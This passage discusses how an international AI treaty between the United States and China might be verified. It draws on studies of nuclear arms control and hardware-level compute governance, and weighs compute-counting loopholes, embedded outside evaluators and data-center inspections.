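*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes that, if governments prepare, the main foreseeable problems in verifying an AI treaty would resemble ones that nuclear inspectors managed to solve. Governments would need a secure way to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and a first working verification system that could later expand.

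By April 2026 that preparation was far from complete. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the methods governments could use immediately were of limited value for a treaty, and that most of those well suited to one needed more research or were speculative. It also warned that disagreements over how to count computation could create loopholes, which would matter for both the 10^26 threshold and the one-third limit.

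Placing outside evaluators inside the companies may be more useful in the short term. An evaluator with the same access as an employee would probably notice a second large run, because it would occupy many staff and a large share of the company's chips. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised such access, but Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither has fully provided it, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

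Governments would guard a national AI project at least as closely. An allowance between the United States and China would work only if each country let inspectors it did not control into its largest data centers. Neither government mentioned inspections when it described their new dialogue.
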